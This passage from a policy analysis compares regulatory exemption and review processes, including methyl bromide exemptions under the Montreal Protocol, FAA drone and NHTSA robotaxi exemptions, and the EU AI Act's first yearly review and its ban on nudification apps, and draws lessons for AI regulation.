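The US amount fell every year until it reached zero in 2017. The last exemption, for 2025, went to a strawberry nursery in Canada. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the phase-out of these uses as complete. Countries can still apply. If any do, UNEP's *TEAP reports*, a list of the panel's planned work, provides for a review in each year to 2028.

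The early figures overstate how quickly farmers gave up the gas, because farmers could also use gas made before the ban. US companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004 and 9,974 tonnes in 2005, more than the US exemption for 2006. TEAP warns that a smaller exemption doesn't prove that growers have switched to something else. Under their own criteria, the parties should have counted these stocks against new production, but they didn't, according to Gareau's *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance* (2017). One difficulty was that the stocks were private property, and their owners didn't have to sell to the growers with exemptions.

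### Why the exemptions shrank

The committee used the most recent approval as the baseline for the next request, and the parties had agreed in 2004 that countries should avoid any increase. After the first round, every US request was smaller than the amount approved for the year before.

Outside review accounts for roughly half of the fall, or slightly more. The United States first requested 10,754 tonnes and ended at zero, and the differences between what it requested and what it received each year add up to about 5,650 tonnes. The rest of the fall came from the government requesting less than it had last received. This estimate may overstate the effect of review, because a government that expects a cut has a reason to request too much.

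Yearly review can't be the only reason exemptions declined, since countries under the same procedure cut them at very different rates. Between 2005 and 2008, exemptions fell by 94% in the EU and 44% in the United States, and the EU had none from 2009. Governments that wanted to end their exemptions early could do so, and the yearly review mainly put pressure on those that didn't.

Better substitutes also helped, some of which would have arrived without any review. TEAP puts the total phase-out at about 62,000 tonnes over 30 years, and critical-use exemptions covered roughly a quarter of that at most. Farmers replaced the rest before their deadlines. The treaty's fund and other donors paid for many of the projects in developing countries, where farmers had replaced 91.5% by 2015. Only the hardest cases and the best-connected users went through the exemption process.

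But the substitutes didn't arrive on schedule. Californian growers had long expected to switch to methyl iodide, which regulators approved in 2008, but it left the market in 2012 after protests about its toxicity. US exemptions still fell from 2,055 tonnes for 2011 to 562 tonnes for 2013. Growers relied more on older fumigants, including chloropicrin, which became more effective at low doses under the gas-tight films that the committee expected exemption holders to use. Using less methyl bromide helped the ozone layer, but the older fumigants have harmed people living near the fields.

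The review achieved little when the obstacle was another regulator, as with the Canadian nursery. Its exemption stayed at 5.261 tonnes from 2011 to 2020. Prince Edward Island refused to let the grower use chloropicrin alone because it might pollute the groundwater, although it allowed a mixture that was one-third chloropicrin. Tests since 2015 had found neither methyl bromide nor chloropicrin in the water. The committee thought chloropicrin could replace methyl bromide, but it had no power over the province. The exemption ended after Canada committed to stop applying and the grower switched to raising plants indoors without soil.

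An AI authority could copy the ratchet only if it had something to count. Methyl bromide exemptions were set in tonnes, so it was obvious each year whether one had grown. A limit on the number of users a system may reach might work the same way, but many AI obligations, such as a duty to test a model, have no natural quantity.

### Strawberry growers and the charge of capture

Brian Gareau, a sociologist, attended the treaty meetings as an observer from 2003. He argues that the United States used its power to protect Californian strawberry growers from foreign competition, especially from China, while presenting the matter as technical.

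The best evidence for this is how the experts changed their advice. In 2003 the American request included almost 2,500 tonnes for strawberry fields, and the committee didn't recommend any of it. It pointed to trials in developing countries, where alternatives had worked as well as methyl bromide for every crop and situation except two. The American delegation replied that California's soils and climate were different and that state limits kept growers from using a rival fumigant widely.

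At the parties' meeting that November, the delegation warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements. In March 2004 the committee advised the parties to grant the exemptions. An EU delegate compared the process to "some kind of auction system". Several African and Latin American countries said the size of the request made it impossible for them to discuss their own phase-out.

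Some of the growers' objections were valid. There were limits on the other fumigant, and steep fields made some alternatives hard to apply. But the first exemption was larger than necessary. American users took 7,170 of the 9,553 tonnes approved for 2005, while companies' older stocks shrank by about 3,000 tonnes. The EU, which had criticised the American request, used only 2,530 of its own 4,393 tonnes.

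Results from the years when the exemptions shrank count against the growers' forecasts. Mayfield and Norman (2012), in *Moving away from methyl bromide*, compared early predictions of harm with those results. Gareau quotes their finding that yields, acreage, exports, revenues and market share all rose in those years, even though Mexican competitors could still use the gas. California's strawberry crop was worth just over $1 billion in 2005. In 2014, when the US exemption was 95% smaller, sales reached $2.5 billion, according to UC Santa Cruz.

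Ending methyl bromide use completely in 2005 might still have been expensive. The studies that predicted low costs assumed a gradual withdrawal, which is what growers got, while those that predicted high costs assumed a sudden end. Growers could reasonably argue that the extra years prevented the predicted harm.

The record is consistent with a limited kind of regulatory capture. An industry of about 600 growers, backed by a powerful government, got a large exemption against the experts' first advice and kept a shrinking one for twelve years. It could not make the exemption permanent, because its government had to request a new amount every year and defend it in front of competitors. If the parties had granted 9,553 tonnes a year for five years at a time, as the EU can with exemptions for electronics, the same pressure in 2004 would have secured far more methyl bromide.

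### The uses nobody reviewed

The treaty's limits don't cover methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which means fumigating goods such as logs, grain and fruit to stop pests from travelling with them. Countries report the amounts but don't have to justify them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) shows that 39 countries used a total of about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, nearly 3,000 times the amount allowed by Canada's last exemption.

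According to TEAP, this use has fallen by about 20% over the past few years, though it rose slightly in 2024. India and the United States account for almost half of it. TEAP estimates that 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year escape into the air, and the amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has fallen little or not at all since 2019. Unreported use may also contribute, since researchers have found 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of unexplained emissions in China.

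The comparison with critical uses is imperfect because an importing country may insist on methyl bromide, and some quarantine pests will probably require it for a long time. But TEAP finds that several alternatives work at least as well for pre-shipment treatment, which usually targets common pests. Exporters have had these substitutes available without having to explain each year why they don't use them.

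The line between the two categories also let some use avoid review. The United States is the only country that classes soil fumigation for nursery plants as quarantine. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes this way in 2009, while the Canadian nursery had to defend about 7 tonnes before the committee. An AI law that reviewed companies' exemptions but left out, for example, anything labelled as research would give developers a similar reason to label their work as research.

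Some countries have cut quarantine use sharply without the treaty's help. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging between 2012 and 2014 but only 2 tonnes in 2023, because it now treats the wood with heat. New Zealand's use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024. Stricter limits on the gas in the air had doubled the cost of using it, so exporters stripped the bark from logs or fumigated them with phosphine on board ship. Part of New Zealand's reduction only moved the use abroad, because some of the logs it sells to India are now fumigated with methyl bromide on arrival.

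## Exemptions for drones and driverless vehicles

Methyl bromide exemptions kept an old product in use for a few more years. Exemptions can also let in new products that the rules did not anticipate, as US regulators have done with drones and driverless vehicles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted more than 5,500 drone exemptions in under two years, then issued a general rule that made most of them unnecessary. In January 2018, General Motors petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, to allow a car without a steering wheel. NHTSA first approved such a car for paying passengers in July 2026, and it was made by a different company.

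### From single drones to a template

US aviation law generally requires aircraft to have an airworthiness certificate, and the FAA had no general rules for commercial drones. In Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress let the Secretary of Transportation decide which drones could fly safely without a certificate while the FAA wrote those rules. In September 2014, the FAA began granting exemptions to companies that showed their flights would not make the airspace less safe.

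At first the FAA studied each application closely and took as long as 215 days, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's 2016 audit, *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The electric utility Southern Company applied in October 2014 to use drones to find downed power lines after storms. It got its exemption on 26 March 2015, the FAA told the Senate Commerce Committee, after film-makers and estate surveyors had received theirs.

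Most applicants wanted to shoot film and television or to collect data from the air, according to Nowak's *FAA Streamlines Section 333 Exemption Process for Commercial UAS Operations*. In April 2015 the FAA therefore introduced "summary grants". If a request closely resembled one the FAA had already approved, contractors checked the paperwork against a list and FAA staff gave it a final review. Typical requests were for flights by day, below 400 feet, within the operator's sight, and away from people and airports. Novel requests still went through the longer review.

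The FAA issued 30 summary grants in a single week in spring 2015. Monthly exemptions rose from 34 in March to more than 150 in April and 314 in May. For a while the agency met its target of deciding within 120 days, until the new process also could not keep up with the number of applications.

The FAA's summary grants let a new applicant rely on evidence that another applicant had supplied. The copyright system's streamlined renewal also reuses old evidence, but only to extend an existing exemption. The FAA was in effect running a class exemption, except that every member of the class had to apply, often through a lawyer. ACUS advises agencies that keep approving similar waivers to consider changing the rule.

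### What the exemptions contributed to the general rule

The FAA changed the rule in June 2016, when it issued Part 107, its regulation for drones under 55 pounds. The regulation took effect that August. The FAA had drafted it before nearly all of the exempted flying took place, so the thousands of exemptions did not prove the case for it. The FAA published its proposal in February 2015 and granted only 34 exemptions that March.

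The exemptions were more useful as a trial of the draft rule. While the FAA spent sixteen months reading more than 4,500 comments on its proposal, a growing number of companies flew under similar limits. The 2016 rule, Part 107, kept several of those limits, and when it took effect operators needed a waiver to fly at night or out of sight. It relaxed other requirements. Exemption holders had needed a pilot's certificate, but Part 107 requires small-drone pilots to pass a knowledge test. FAA officials told the auditors that the rule was generally more permissive than the exemptions.

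The FAA learned much less about safety than one might expect from the number of exemptions. It did not check that applicants understood the conditions of their exemptions or could meet them. The auditors found exemption holders flying without the required pilot's licence, and others who said they hadn't realised that they could not fly at night. The FAA often didn't know where a drone was. The only address it had might be that of the applicant's lawyer, and one operator flew at twelve locations in six states within a month.

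One FAA office received reports that an approved operator was regularly flying at night, but passed them on only four months later, when an inspector following up a complaint asked for them. Pilots and others reported over 1,100 drone sightings in 2015, up from 238 in 2014, and 71% of the sightings were at or above the 400-foot ceiling. Hobbyists may account for many of these, since owners had registered more than 500,000 drones by late 2016, but the FAA's scattered records made it hard to tell.

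The FAA therefore knew who wanted to fly, why, and which conditions they would accept, but it had far less evidence on how the flights had gone. The six official test sites didn't fill this gap. They had hosted just over 195 flights by March 2015, and the FAA could not tell them what to study because it gave them no money, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. An AI regulator that hopes to learn from exemptions would have to decide what data it needs before granting any.

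The United States was also slower than countries that had started with rules. Australia, Canada, France and the United Kingdom already had well-established drone regulations in 2015, and GAO found that Canada and France allowed more commercial flying than the United States did. Canada had exempted two categories of small drones from government certification, so their operators didn't have to file thousands of near-identical requests.

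Under Part 107, the FAA still decided harder requests case by case, such as those for flights at night or beyond the pilot's sight. Inspector general staff quoted in The Robot Report counted over 1,000 applications for waivers from the new rule and over 300 approvals. They warned the FAA not to let another backlog build up.

### The test for vehicles

A company can't sell a vehicle in the United States unless it meets every applicable federal safety standard, and regulators wrote many of the standards with a human driver in mind. The brake standard, for example, requires a pedal. Part 555 of the federal transport regulations lets NHTSA exempt a manufacturer if the exemption serves the public interest and at least one of four grounds applies:

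- Meeting the standard would cause serious financial hardship to a small manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- It would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without making it unreasonably less safe.
- The standard would stop the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

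Hardship exemptions last up to three years. Other exemptions last up to two and cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. The time limits apply to building the vehicles, which can stay on the road for the rest of their lives under the exemption's conditions.

As with electronics in the EU, a company that applies for renewal on time keeps its exemption until the agency decides. For NHTSA, the application is due at least 60 days before the exemption ends. But the yearly cap limits how much the company can gain from a delay.

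### Nuro and General Motors

| Petition | Filed | Comments opened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, car based on the Chevrolet Bolt | January 2018 | Spring 2019 | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| Nuro, delivery vehicle | October 2018 | March 2019 | Granted February 2020 |
| General Motors, Cruise Origin | 2022 | July 2022 | Withdrawn October 2024 |
| Zoox, robotaxi | August 2025 | March 2026 | Granted July 2026 |

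Nuro's petition was the easiest of the four. Its R2X carries goods but no people and can't go faster than 25 miles an hour. As a low-speed vehicle, it has to meet only one safety standard, which doesn't require human controls. Nuro asked to leave out the mirrors and the approved windshield, and to let the reversing camera's picture stay on while the vehicle moved forward.

NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) compares two nearly identical vehicles, one that meets these requirements and one that doesn't. With nobody on board, the mirrors and glass would benefit no one and the rearview image could distract no one, so the noncompliant version was no less safe. Both versions would use the same driving software, so NHTSA could reach this finding without judging how well the software drove. Even this simple case took almost sixteen months. The exemption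 covered up to 5,000 vehicles, and its reporting duties lasted for the life of each one.

General Motors had a harder case to make because its cars would carry passengers. A compliant version of such a car has a pedal and a steering wheel that a person could use. Whether the car is as safe without them depends largely on its software, and NHTSA had no standard for how well an automated system should drive.

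The agency reviewed the first General Motors petition for 15 months before asking for public comment. In October 2020, still without a decision, General Motors and its self-driving unit, Cruise, announced they would withdraw the petition and apply for an exemption for the Origin, a new vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. In the second petition, they asked for exemptions from six standards and permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

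The City and County of San Francisco (2023), where Cruise was running driverless cars, told NHTSA in a comment that it knew of no state or federal agency that collected data on the new hazards of driverless operation. It wanted NHTSA to make such data a condition of any approval.

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and dragged her 20 feet. The Justice Department said that Cruise had failed to disclose key details of the crash to federal regulators (Reuters, *US closes probe into GM Cruise self-driving vehicles over pedestrian risks*, 2025). California revoked Cruise's permit for driverless cars. In July 2024 General Motors shelved the Origin, a self-driving vehicle without a steering wheel, in favour of a new version of the Bolt (Shepardson, *GM puts self-driving vehicle without steering wheel on hold*, 2024). NHTSA had still not ruled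 on the exemption petition, and a company spokesperson cited "the uncertain path to regulatory compliance" as one reason for the switch.

The crash probably did more to end the Origin than the wait did, and it made NHTSA's caution look sensible. But in the about fifteen months between opening the comment period and the crash, the agency had not granted or denied the exemption, or said what further evidence it wanted.

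### Faster handling and the Zoox exemption

By June 2025 only one company had received a Part 555 exemption for an autonomous vehicle, according to Sidley's *Department of Transportation Announces a Streamlined Regulatory Exemption Process for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). That month Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy complained of "unnecessary red tape", and NHTSA (2025) promised to decide most requests "within months rather than years".

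NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the delays arose because the agency kept having to ask applicants for more information and struggled to write fixed conditions for the whole life of a vehicle whose software would keep changing. The agency responded with more detailed instructions for applicants and with operating conditions that it could revise after granting an exemption.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was the first test. In July 2022 it announced that it had originally taken a different route, certifying its vehicle, which has no steering wheel, as meeting all the standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that claim in March 2023 and closed it in August 2025 without needing to settle the matter, because it had just given Zoox's 64 vehicles a demonstration exemption (NHTSA, 2025). That exemption came from a separate programme for research and demonstrations, which NHTSA had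 used to exempt 347 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024 and extended in 2025 to vehicles built in the United States.

Zoox still needed a Part 555 exemption to charge passengers. It applied on 22 August 2025 for relief from parts of eight standards. NHTSA sent it questions, published the application on 11 March 2026 and gave the public 30 days to comment, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The public could read only a redacted version, because Zoox had asked NHTSA to keep some of its evidence confidential.

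The notice drew 120 comments. The American Council of the Blind (2026) and the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, supported the petition. TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, said that Zoox had not supplied the verifiable information needed to show equal safety. It urged NHTSA to reject the petition or else require Zoox to keep control of its vehicles at all times.

NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The process took a little over eleven months, nearly seven of them before the comment period opened. That is slow by the standards of AI development but faster than Nuro's sixteen months, even though Zoox had the harder case.

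Zoox's exemption comes with strict conditions. According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather, and send NHTSA monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and it can order the whole fleet to stop if it sees an imminent risk.

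Zoox's exemption freed it from some design rules, but the company accepted duties that no safety standard contains, whereas an exemption normally leaves its holder with fewer duties than everyone else. NHTSA can thus use an exemption to tighten its control of a new technology, but only over companies that need one. A rival that keeps the steering wheel can meet every standard without showing NHTSA how well its software drives, although the agency can still act against a dangerous defect.

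Zoox can ask for wider operating limits at any time, for instance to enter a new city, and NHTSA can agree without reopening the exemption. This is the fastest way to update conditions among the processes covered so far, and a regulator could copy it for AI systems that change every few months. Its weakness is that few outsiders take part. Under NHTSA's guidance, officials discuss the conditions with the applicant before a grant and publish each authorisation when they issue it, but the guidance does not provide for public comment on later changes.

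### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA also wants to remove the need for many of these exemptions. According to its July 2026 announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, it has proposed changes to its standards on gear shifting, windshield defrosting and wiping, tyre placards and brakes, and plans to revise several others. The agency says exemptions for individual vehicles may no longer be necessary once it finishes.

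The list nearly matches what Zoox needed. Of the eight standards in its exemption, NHTSA has proposed changes to three and announced plans to change another four. The exception is the standard for window glass.

NHTSA told Zoox that the company's reports would help the agency develop a national standard for automated driving, so this exemption was more clearly meant to produce evidence than the drone exemptions were. But NHTSA is rewriting the design standards before it can learn much from those reports. In the week it approved Zoox's exemption, it was already extending the comment period on the brake proposal. The FAA similarly drafted Part 107 before it had granted most of its drone exemptions.

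The order of NHTSA's next steps matters more, because it could finish changing its design standards, which specify what a vehicle must contain, before it has a performance standard for how well a vehicle must drive. It has only begun work on a performance standard, through a three-year, $5 million research partnership. If the design changes come first, companies could sell any number of cars without steering wheels, free of the conditions that now come with an exemption. NHTSA has also withdrawn a January 2025 proposal for a voluntary oversight programme that might have filled part of that gap.

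### Why the drone route moved faster

The number of applications explains much of the difference between the two agencies. The FAA had thousands of similar requests, so it could reuse its work on the first few dozen many times. NHTSA had only a handful, for vehicles as different as a delivery pod and a robotaxi that needed exemptions from six standards, and could reuse little from one to the next. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025) reported that the agency had gone years without acting on several petitions.

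Robotaxi companies also had less reason to apply for exemptions. A business that wanted to use a drone had to get one, but a robotaxi company could instead install its software in a car with pedals and a steering wheel, as General Motors did when it went back to the Bolt. This easy alternative reduced the number of petitions, and therefore the pressure on NHTSA to design a better process.

The standard of proof may matter most. The FAA could make a small drone fairly safe by keeping it low, in sight and away from people, whatever the quality of its software. No such limits work for a car that carries passengers through a city, so NHTSA has to judge the driving itself. It avoided that judgment for Nuro by comparing twin vehicles, but General Motors and Zoox couldn't use that method. The best evidence about a new robotaxi comes from running a fleet of them, which a company can't do commercially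 until it has an exemption. The demonstration programme partly solves this by letting a company collect some of that evidence before it applies.

The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year makes an exemption less valuable to manufacturers, though it doesn't explain why NHTSA took so long to decide. A manufacturer that spends heavily on a new vehicle can't recover much from the 5,000 it could deploy in two years, and General Motors described the Bolt as the more "scalable" choice. The cap also limits how much a regulator can learn. It doesn't yet constrain Zoox, which had 64 vehicles in 2025.

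The evidence on staffing is thin. The FAA brought in contractors to handle routine applications, but its inspectors still complained that they had too little training to oversee drones. Simshauser's letter didn't mention a staff shortage at NHTSA, though an agency is unlikely to disclose one in a public letter. NHTSA took fifteen months to prepare the first General Motors petition for comment, which suggests that more staff, or staff who knew more about software, would have helped.

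Finally, Congress had told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace, with September 2015 as the target for the rule, and had created the exemptions for use until the rule was finished. The FAA finished the rule, Part 107, nine months late, but it had to keep working on it however well the exemptions were going. Part 555, by contrast, is a general exemption power that isn't tied to a new rule, and efforts in Congress to update vehicle law for automated driving have stalled.

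## Scheduled reviews in the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law

US regulators reviewed drones and robotaxis because companies applied to them. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 instead require yearly reviews, whether or not anyone requests them. The European Commission published its first yearly review in May 2026, more than nine months late. The only clear gap it found concerned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, which lawmakers had agreed to ban two weeks earlier.

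### What the Commission can change by itself

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 5 prohibits a few practices, such as using AI to read employees' emotions at work. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. Companies may sell high-risk systems if they meet detailed requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight.

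Under Article 7, the Commission can add, change or remove high-risk uses by delegated act, the same kind of measure it uses for exemptions in electronics. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months.

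The Commission has no such power over the prohibitions. To add a prohibition, it has to propose a bill to Parliament and the Council.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers have extra duties if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change that threshold by delegated act.

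The review dates below come from Article 112, which the European Commission publishes on its help site for the Act.

| Part of the Act | Scheduled review | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight areas | Every year | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Prohibited practices | Every year | Parliament and the Council |
| The eight areas themselves | By August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and the Council |
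| Transparency duties | By August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and the Council |
| Compute threshold for general-purpose models | Only in the general review of the Act, due by August 2029 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

The AI Act's review schedule doesn't match the Commission's powers well. The Commission must review the prohibitions every year but can't change them. It can change the compute threshold, which will probably become outdated sooner than most of the Act, but it doesn't have to review that threshold every year. Article 112 also gives outsiders no right to petition for a change and sets no consequence for a late review.

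The yearly reviews last as long as the Commission's delegated powers. The first five-year term of those powers ends in August 2029, but the powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### Who took part in the first review

In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission said it would consider a new prohibition only if a practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights, was not already on the list of prohibited practices, and fell into a gap left by other EU laws. For high-risk uses, it applied the comparison in Article 7 and added that "merely technological novelty or public concern" does not make a use qualify.

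The Commission first consulted the member states in May and June 2025, at subgroup meetings of the AI Board, which brings together national representatives to advise on the Act. Most of the states present saw no need to change the prohibitions, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of the high-risk list, seven of them in writing. They thought changes were premature because enforcement had not begun and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

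A public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses.

| Respondents | Responses |
|---|---|
| Companies | 150 |
| Individuals | 138 |
| Associations | 93 |
| Other organisations | 81 |
| Civil society organisations | 56 |
| Research institutes, universities and think tanks | 24 |
| Consumer organisations | 5 |

The individuals included 35 independent experts, 34 providers of AI systems and 28 academics. Turnout was far higher than for the EU's consultation on lead alloys. Answering a questionnaire takes much less work than filing a legal brief.

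The consultation answers are weak evidence on whether the lists of prohibited and high-risk AI uses were adequate. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, and only some questions were about changing the lists. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and around 20% suggested changes to the high-risk list. The Commission treated everyone who skipped those questions as satisfied with the lists, but some of them probably had no opinion or wanted to discuss something else.

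### What the incident data showed

The Commission also studied reports of harm in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses AI to collect incidents, mostly from news coverage. The monitor had 3,791 incidents for the period from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025.

Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 10% involved products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which the yearly review doesn't cover. The Commission looked more closely at around 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents. About two thirds of these related to the prohibitions and the rest to the high-risk areas.

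The European Commission acknowledged that the database is incomplete, that nobody has verified all the entries, and that many of the incidents happened outside Europe. The summaries were often too short to show which rule would apply, so the Commission mostly wrote of a "substantial part" or a "small part" of the incidents instead of giving figures.

The age of the evidence is a bigger problem. The data stopped almost a year before the review came out. With a yearly cut-off, new facts would also wait about six months on average to be included, so they would take about a year and a half to reach the findings, before anyone starts drafting a change.

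### What the Commission decided to monitor

The review proposed no amendment to either list. Instead, the Commission marked about ten subjects for monitoring, most of which governments or respondents had raised. These were possible candidates for prohibition:

- AI systems for developing or spreading malware
- emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration
- manipulative or addictive design
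- scams and financial fraud.

Other subjects were possible additions to the high-risk list, including companion and mental-health chatbots, debt collection, tenant screening, and insurance other than life and health. The Commission is also watching AI that helps authorities issue licences for firearms or explosives, a wider range of AI in critical infrastructure, and political disinformation.

The chatbots are a good test of this approach because one member state and many respondents raised them. The Commission answered that a chatbot sold to treat an illness is already a medical device, and that the most harmful ones may break the existing rules against manipulation. Providers of other chatbots must at least tell users that they are talking to a machine. Most of these chatbots fit none of the uses on the high-risk list, so the Commission plans to collect more evidence "in the coming years".

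That is reasonable for a borderline case but slow for a product that is spreading quickly. If the chatbots don't fit any of the eight areas either, the Commission can't add them itself, and its review of the areas isn't due until August 2028.

In 2025, one member state suggested a ban on AI made for malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough. By September 2026, OpenAI had a model that met its own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In the following month or two, an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous capabilities for cyberattacks. The suggested ban would not have covered a general-purpose model, but the Commission's assessment of the risk was out of date by the time the review came out.

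### How the deepfake ban became law

The Commission reached its firmest conclusion about AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It found that the existing prohibitions on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities did not apply, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package of simplification laws, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. In January 2026 Grok, the AI model on the social network X, faced a backlash for generating nudity. A cross-party group of 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on nudity apps under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline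 for its first review of the Act's prohibitions.

Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature, but researchers at AI Forensics found that users could bypass the restrictions (The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*). In a working document dated 11 February, France and Spain proposed adding a ban to Article 5, according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*.

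The Commission did not lead this effort. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told four members of Parliament that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance (Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*). Campaigners disagreed, and AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that such laws mainly address how sexual deepfakes spread on platforms and supported a ban on creating them.

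In a March letter, the Commission told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament, that the AI Act's current prohibitions did not cover sexual deepfakes. *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported the letter on 11 March.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the bill on 6 May. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note of 13 May, contains the agreed text, including the ban on nudification apps. The Commission adopted its review on 20 May, with a footnote that still described the bill as under negotiation, although only the formal votes remained. Parliament voted for the bill on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*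 (2026)).

### How much the review contributed

The published review can't have caused the ban, because the ban's text was settled before the review came out. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions Article 112(1) in its preamble only to note that the prohibitions are subject to review. It justifies the ban by the spread of the technology, not by any finding from the Commission's assessment.

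A better case for the review rests on the March letter. The Commission was then finishing its assessment. Its view that the Act left a gap reached lawmakers while they were still negotiating, and undercut the argument that existing law was enough. But Parliament members, France and Spain had all asked for the ban before the letter became public. The Grok scandal put the ban on the agenda, though the review may have made it easier to defend.

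The review could have mattered more if it had been on time. The incident data stopped in May 2025 and already included cases of sexual deepfakes. Publishing the report in August 2025 would have given the Commission the finding three months before it proposed the Omnibus and well before the backlash against Grok. Whether the Commission would have acted on it is doubtful, given Virkkunen's position in 2026.

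Lawmakers were also lucky that a suitable bill, the Omnibus, was already in progress. The ban was in force less than eleven months after the 57 members' letter. Without the Omnibus, the Commission would have had to propose a new law, and the AI Act took three years from proposal to adoption. A yearly review of the prohibitions is much less useful when no such bill is in progress.

The ban covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who haven't consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. Providers may not release a system made to produce this material, or a more general tool that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they set out to create the material.

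Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or sufficiently reduce it. Providers therefore have to improve their filters as better ones appear, without any review, petition or amendment. This is probably the fastest way to keep an obligation current. The drawback is that a provider can't look up in advance exactly what a regulator will accept.

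### Postponed duties and a new power to limit them

The same regulation delayed the high-risk duties. Duties for the uses in Annex III will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance weren't ready. The Commission had requested them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers have since updated.

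Many high-risk systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the duties start doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. A developer that updates its product often may therefore lose the exemption quickly. Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The regulation also created something close to an exemption, under which the Commission may limit certain duties for high-risk AI in products if other EU product law gives equal or better protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that name the systems, duties and conditions. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. For machinery, lawmakers went further and moved nearly all the requirements into the EU's machinery rules.

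This differs from the exemptions for lead and mercury because no company has to apply and the Commission must show that the protection is equivalent. The law also sets no end date for the limits, and Article 112 doesn't tell the Commission to recheck them every year. If AI changes so much that a product rule written for simpler software stops being equivalent, somebody will have to notice, and companies that benefit from the limit have little reason to point it out.

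### Reviewing rules before they apply

The prohibitions had applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. The high-risk duties had not started. The governments were right that the European Commission had little experience to work with, and the Commission itself gave this as the reason for its limited findings.

The review argued that a more substantive evaluation would be possible only after the prohibitions had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge. The prohibitions had already applied for more than fifteen months when the review came out. Its stronger argument was the lack of enforcement, because a company can ignore a rule for a year without anyone learning much about the rule.

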